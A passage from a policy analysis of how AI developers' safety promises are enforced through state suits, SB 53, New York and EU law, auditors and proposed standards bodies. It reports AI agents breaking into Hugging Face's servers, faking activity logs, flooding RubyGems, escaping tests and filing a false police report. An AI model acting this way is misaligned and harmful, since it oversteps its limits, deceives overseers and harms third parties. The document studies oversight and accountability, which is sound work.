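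Bonta's suit does not include a separate claim that OpenAI broke its 2025 agreement. But the state names the Foundation as a defendant and says it is responsible for overseeing the company's safety practices, so the structure the attorneys general approved may help make the Foundation answerable for the break-in.

Few other developers could face conditions like these. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI and needed their approval to reorganise it. Google and Meta have never been charities and don't need such approval, so a state can't demand a safety committee in return for it.

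### Claims by investors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Shareholders can now sue over its statements about safety under two main laws.

Before selling shares, a company files a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of those shares can sue if it contained a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or that they read the document. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also covers later statements, including blog posts and safety reports, but investors who sue under it must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

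Suppose the registration statement had described a security control that did not exist, and the share price fell to $60 when the truth came out. Buyers who paid the $83 offer price could claim up to $23 a share. Across the 980 million shares in the base offering, that is about $22.5 billion, far more than most consumer penalties. In the earlier formula, *C* would be large enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size. But shareholders can recover only if they have a loss, and by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Someone who had bought at that price and still held the shares would have had nothing to recover under the 1933 law.

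Federal law also protects many forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not those made in connection with an initial public offering. Warnings can still help a company there, because they make it harder for investors to argue that it misled them. Anthropic warned in its amended registration statement that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

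A safety promise can matter to investors even if it doesn't directly affect profits. Massey Energy, a mining company, had publicly stressed its commitment to safety before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. Its shareholders sued over those statements, a judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. The money went to investors, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims. Investors' suits can deter a company from misleading the public about danger, but they compensate only for financial losses, and only if the share price reacts.

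### Private suits over the break-in

Private groups have sued over the break-in on their own behalf rather than in a class action for everyone affected. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

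LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a developer from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Even if OpenAI can't use that defence, LASST may struggle to prove that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI says that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. LASST must also show that it suffered a loss of its own, so Hugging Face, whose servers the agents entered, would be a more natural plaintiff.

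In November four other nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. They want court orders rather than damages. They cite the Hugging Face attack and incidents at other companies, such as a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police.

As private plaintiffs, these nonprofits must have lost money or property to sue. The California Supreme Court made that requirement easier to meet in 2023, when it held that an association could qualify by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatened its mission. The nonprofits must still persuade a judge that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and that a court is the right body to restrain a whole industry.

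The nonprofits' case also depends much less on false assurances than Bonta's, which accuses OpenAI of making its work sound too safe. They argue that the companies have been "frank" about the dangers, and quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They use these warnings to argue that the industry's work is too dangerous to continue. A cautious lawyer could conclude from the two suits that a developer should say as little as possible about safety, including both reassurances and warnings.

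## Laws that bind companies to their own published rules

A legislature can require a developer to publish safety rules and follow them. The developer still chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. The state acts if the developer publishes nothing, misleads people about what it does or breaks its own rules.

California passed the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes a comparable duty, with much larger fines.

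### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

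A company that trains an equally capable model with less computing power escapes the duties for that model. California's Department of Technology must recommend better definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

A large frontier developer owes the following:

| When | Duty |
|---|---|
| At all times | Publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, and comply with it |
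| At least once a year | Review the framework |
| Within 30 days of a material change | Publish the new version and the reason for the change |
| On or before a model's release | Publish a summary of the risk assessments made under the framework, their results and the part outsiders played |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models |
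| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to the same office |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell the police or another suitable authority |

The ten subjects include thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, protection of model weights and the risks of using models internally. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each but sets no minimum. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside testing by explaining that it doesn't use outside testers.

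The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. As under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not need to show that anyone believed them. But the company has a defence if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

#### Incidents and whistleblowers

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

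- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Reports of these incidents are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the legislature and the governor will receive an annual summary that does not identify companies.

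Outsiders would struggle to detect most breaches of a framework, so employees are an important source of evidence. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

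These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer on an unrelated team who finds a concealed incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

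Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations.

### Testing the law on OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The February 2026 accusation concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against deceptive or disobedient behaviour by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

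OpenAI replied that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was not ambiguous at all.

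OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Even if the interpretation was honest, a company has little reason to write a rule clearly if it can clarify it on the day it applies. A judge could settle the meaning only if the attorney general sued, and his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

#### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since broken the law three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports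 that OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of these models in any of the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the law. The wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives each side something to use:

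| Passage in the framework | What helps the accusation | What helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | Tiers are the normal method | OpenAI decides when they are appropriate |
| "Currently, we estimate" the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control | This promise has no qualifier | It does not mention publishing the estimates |
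| The tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", except for AI self-improvement | OpenAI should at least have a settled method for self-improvement | The Preparedness Framework already covers self-improvement |
| The section on manipulation has no table of tiers | Manipulation is one of the four listed risks | OpenAI can't assign a tier that it never defined |

The framework alone does not clearly require OpenAI to publish a tier for each model, but SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its assessments under the framework and their results by the time it releases the model. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, it should have published at least a summary of that result. If it made no such assessment, it has to explain why one was not "appropriate and practicable" for a model it considered unusually dangerous.

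The accusation is weakest on hacking. OpenAI publicly rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which describes that level in almost the same way as the newer document describes Tier 3. Anyone who knows the rating therefore knows nearly everything the tier would have revealed. The complaint about manipulation is also doubtful under California law, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

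The case is strongest on loss of control. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of this risk as such, so OpenAI can't simply point to the same result under another name. OpenAI might argue that its published tests of Astra's alignment assess the risk. That would be a reasonable defence if the tests covered the abilities in the tiers, such as evading monitoring, but readers shouldn't have to work out for themselves which tests cover which abilities.

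#### Why a company keeps two frameworks

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to separate the documents. It uses the Preparedness Framework to develop its own methods, some of which go beyond the law, and the framework's definitions don't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. A single document for California and the EU can use the terms in their laws and change when the laws do.

The separation also reduces the number of promises a court can enforce. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the legal document as much thinner than the voluntary one, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has an interest in stricter rules, but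 a company's lawyers would have an obvious reason to prefer a legal document with fewer binding commitments.

The attorney general could challenge the arrangement. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also describes the Preparedness Framework fairly well. OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. A court might therefore hold OpenAI to both, whatever it calls them. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to anything a frontier developer publishes, including the voluntary document.

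### Why the law missed the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, but California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm to people or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused neither. Only the one on deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider its elements in turn:

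1. The model must use deception against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen information to complete its test, but in July nobody outside knew whether they had tried to hide this.
2. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and not to encourage deception or an attack on a real company. This element was therefore arguably met.
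3. The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy, because the break-in hurt no one and caused limited financial loss.

The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. KQED read it too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

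The argument for reporting has become stronger since July. In late August the independent evaluator METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is good evidence of deception. Snow testified before that report appeared. The claim could still fail on the third element, but agents that conceal an attack on another company are more alarming than agents that take a shortcut.

A report would have revealed little anyway, since it needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. If a law requires reports only after mass casualties, the government will mostly learn things it would already know. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of unexpected events and security failures before anyone gets hurt, and giving agencies the power to investigate.

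#### The amendments OpenAI requested

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that on 21 August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development.

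According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify, but the thousands of packages that OpenAI's agents allegedly uploaded to RubyGems might not, because flooding a public library with files doesn't necessarily expose anything confidential.

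A later version, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), was somewhat broader. In it, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for prompt written notice to an organisation whenever a model gets past that organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face after discovering the attack, though Hugging Face noticed it first.

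Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the monitoring, but added that the protections might still be necessary. His concern about smaller developers is limited as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

OpenAI made its request too late in the year to have much chance. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026) shows that the session ended within about two weeks. On 9 September Lehane endorsed four other bills that had reached the governor. None of them amended SB 53, so the law appears to have stayed unchanged. CIO Dive reported that Newsom later signed two of the four, which set up a voluntary system of independent assessments and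 a state register of AI auditors.

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois's SB 315 also use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an incident like the break-in would raise the same doubts in all three states. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

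The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, whether or not they sign the code of practice. A provider that signs the code writes its own framework, but the European Commission can decide that the provider's safeguards fall short of the Act even if it followed that framework.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
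|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies, from January 2027 | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| To do what? | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | The same, with faster incident reports | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
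| Who can see whether it was done? | The public in part; the Office of Emergency Services; some employees | The public in part; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| Who may act on a breach? | The attorney general | The attorney general | The Commission |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible limits on sales |

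If a company signs the code, the Commission concentrates on whether it follows the code. A company that declines, as Meta did, has to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Meta thought that the code created legal uncertainty and that it went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

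The code also covers some incidents that California's law misses. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has died. The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess, which explains why the category appears in OpenAI's framework although SB 53 doesn't mention it.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* in The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, which may give the companies a defence.

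### Whether the penalties deter

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion can gain $40 million by skipping eight weeks of testing that its framework requires, as in the earlier example. It expects a one-in-five chance that someone detects the breach and acts on it. In the table, the developer does this with three models, each state counts three violations and the Commission imposes one fine. The total gain stays at $40 million to keep the comparison simple.

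| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, *C* | $3 million | $7 million | $900 million |
| Expected cost, *p* × *C*, if *p* is one in five | $0.6 million | $1.4 million | $180 million |
| Chance needed to outweigh the gain | Impossible | Impossible | About 4.4% |

California's penalty for a single violation would not deter this company even if it were certain to be caught. To deter it, the state would have to count more than 40 violations, or more than 200 if the chance of being caught stayed at one in five. The maximum penalty is also fixed, so it is a smaller share of revenue for larger developers. It equals 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.003% for one that earns $30 billion.

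The European figure is a maximum, and actual fines depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, or $90 million, the company would comply only if it expected at least a 44% chance of being fined. The Commission's ability to inspect models is therefore as important as the size of the fine.

A company that breaks SB 53 risks more than penalties. A court's finding that it ignored its own safety rules could drive away customers and support other lawsuits. The attorney general could also argue that the violation is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law and ask a judge to order the company to change its conduct. This seems possible because SB 53 adds to existing law instead of replacing it, though OpenAI or another defendant would probably contest the argument.

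### Whether companies will write weaker rules

The main objection to these laws is that, like deception suits, they reward companies for promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarised SB 53 as requiring companies to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

Anthropic's thin compliance document is the clearest evidence for this objection. OpenAI's phrase "where appropriate and practicable" also looks like a legal precaution. But both companies had weakened some voluntary promises before any law made them binding, and competition would have pushed them to do so anyway. These examples therefore don't show how much of the weakness the law caused.

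A binding rule can also distort the tests that trigger it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A company would presumably feel more pressure if it faced a fine as well as a delay.

Companies can avoid a test by deciding that nothing has triggered it. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then later said it had run more. SB 53 leaves each developer to explain how it decides whether a model has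 changed enough to need a new report.

The law also allows a company to weaken its framework without warning. The company has to publish a material change within 30 days, but it can rely on the change before publishing it. A developer could relax a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new threshold and the reasons for it several weeks later. The six-month notice period proposed earlier for voluntary frameworks would fix this if legislators applied it to every change that weakens a safeguard.

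In defence of flexible rules, Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to identify the best standards, so leaving the details to technologists may be a strength. A bad statutory test could keep companies measuring an obsolete danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that the main requirements in OpenAI's proposals for a federal law depend on methods "that do not yet exist", including measures of loss of control.

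Even weak frameworks have some value under SB 53. Before the law, companies did not have to publish a framework. Now outsiders can compare the documents, identify vague ones and quote a company's own rules in a complaint, as the Midas Project did. The ban on misleading statements also makes it riskier for a company to describe a weak safeguard as a strong one.

Minimum standards could preserve much of this flexibility. A legislature could require every framework to name a test, a result that triggers action and the action that follows, without itself choosing the test for, say, biological weapons. It could also ban qualifiers such as "where appropriate" from those parts of the framework and require the company to publish each model's test result.

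xAI's experience illustrates what a precise rule achieves. In August 2025 it set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see the discrepancy. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That may reflect real improvement or training aimed at the benchmark, and a minimum standard would need regular revision to limit such gaming.

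### How the federal bills would change this

By early December 2026 Congress had several proposals that would go beyond enforcing a company's own rules. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

| Proposal | Main difference from SB 53 |
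|---|---|
| Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties |

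Requiring approval before release would make penalties less important, because a company could not profit from a model that the regulator had refused to approve. But the regulator would have to judge safety itself, so the problem of missing tests would remain. Evaluators inside a company could see failures like the Hugging Face break-in before the company released the model involved, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

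An emergency-powers proposal from July 2026 would set penalties more in proportion to the size of the largest developers. MINT Lab (2026), a research group that studies the ethics of AI, describes fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that disobeyed such an order for 30 days could owe $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

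None of the three Commerce Department proposals would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could continue to enforce companies' frameworks alongside a federal regulator. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before new members take their seats in January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

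## Outside auditors and industry standards bodies

A company's safety rules are hard to enforce if only the company knows whether it follows them. An outside auditor, a person or firm that checks whether the company does what it says, can make breaches easier to detect. How much an audit helps depends on who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard is used, who reads the report and what happens if it is bad.

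A weakness in one of these can cancel the benefit of getting the others right. The earlier developer gains $40 million by skipping eight weeks of testing and loses $100 million if someone acts on the breach. Suppose its auditor would notice 80% of breaches and report half of those, and readers would act on half of the reports. The chance *p* is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in five, so the expected cost of skipping the tests is $20 million, half of what the developer gains. If the auditor reported 90% of the breaches they noticed, the expected cost would rise to $36 million, still less than the gain. If readers also acted on 80% of the reports, it would rise to about $58 million, and the developer would do better to run the tests.

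### Five choices in designing an audit

An auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason not to offend it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares this with credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities, and 83% of them later lost it, according to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis.

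Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for false audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. Many of these auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy. This cut the share of factories that auditors falsely reported as compliant by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays. Its findings do suggest that results clustered just on the passing side of a threshold can be a sign of a captured audit.

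The auditor also needs access. AI companies currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A company may therefore deny a tester who reports an embarrassing result access to its next model. One sign of poor access is a report that gives test scores for the finished model but doesn't cover how the company trained it or used it internally. A contract can require auditors to list everything they requested but did not get. Nguyen and colleagues recommend multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access", as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

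Giving outside auditors wider access also creates risks. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, because an outside contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. An organisation that held unreleased models from every leading developer would also be an attractive target for spies.

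Choosing the standard is harder in AI than in accounting, because there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Models soon reach the top score on many tests, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the company updates the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring to certifying a model at a single point in time. But a company can follow every procedure and still build a dangerous model. A standard that every company passes every year is probably too easy.

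If only a company's managers can read an audit report, they can shelve it or quote only the flattering parts. Publishing the full report could be worse if it explains how to steal a model or make a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving the company confidential findings and giving the government classified details. Outsiders could then see that a rating had fallen without learning how to exploit the weakness.

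Finally, someone has to act on a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. She warned that evaluations could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". The usual sign of this is that the same finding appears in one report after another.

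### The accord's auditors and the August review

In 2026 the US government arranged two kinds of outside check on frontier developers, the auditors that the White House accord's six signatories must hire by 31 December and a government review of models before release. Both leave several of these choices to the companies or keep them secret:

| Choice | Auditors under the White House accord | Government review under the August framework |
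|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company? | An auditor the company hires | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| What may they see? | Whatever the company's contract with the auditor allows | A nearly finished model, for up to 30 days |
| Against which standard? | Whether the controls work as intended | Secret |
| Who reads the result? | A committee of the company's board | The administration |
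| What follows a bad result? | The company's internal team should fix the problem | No announced consequence |

The auditor's job is unclear. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, however, each company is to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring safety requires continuing access to the models, while assessing controls might require only documents and interviews. Because the company writes the contract, it can choose the narrower job. Readers therefore need to see the auditor's terms of engagement to judge what its conclusion is worth.

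Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a stock exchange's proposal to require annual independent examinations of listed companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting. An exchange can enforce its rules by removing a company's shares from trading, and it needs only the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to adopt them, not a new law. But the rules would bind only companies that list there, and a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere.

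The government review began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for carrying this out, but the administration did not publish its text.

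Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it does not clearly define either term. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. During the review, officials would hold the model in a secure environment and log who used it, and the company's staff would have limited access.

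These terms leave two large gaps. Companies hand over models as close to launch as possible, so the review would miss dangers that arise during research, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry the US government. American open-weight developers complain that customers may prefer rivals whose models the government has reviewed.

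Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a company could train its model to pass them and an enemy could learn what officials fear. This doesn't justify withholding the scope of the review, the duties of each side or what happens if officials find a problem. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Without the text, nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether a company that released a model without review broke its word or had a model that didn't need review.

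Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite objection, telling Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. A company that sells to the government may hesitate to ignore its officials, even if they have no formal power to stop a release. That gives the review some force, but officials could also use it for reasons unrelated to safety, and secrecy would make this hard to detect.

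### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body on the same model. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how it would work:

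1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are open.
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model for review "up to 30 days before release".
3. The body tests it for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception, working with federal agencies where national security is at stake.
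4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would first design its tests with the companies, but later write its own and keep them secret. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

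The proposal is more specific than most principle sets, but "up to 30 days" sets a maximum and no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would comply. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis gives no date or numerical criterion for making the system compulsory, so a company that preferred the voluntary stage could keep arguing that the tests were not ready.

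*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. The Trump administration considered a similar body, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised the president against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), and a draft executive order stalled.

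OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

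According to Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The last job could be especially useful, because companies would no longer each decide what "robust" or "appropriate" means. The founders had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round.

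#### What FINRA can do that a voluntary body can't

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without a statute, they could come only from contracts with its members:

| Power | FINRA | An AI body without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies join | Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong | Companies can stay out or leave |
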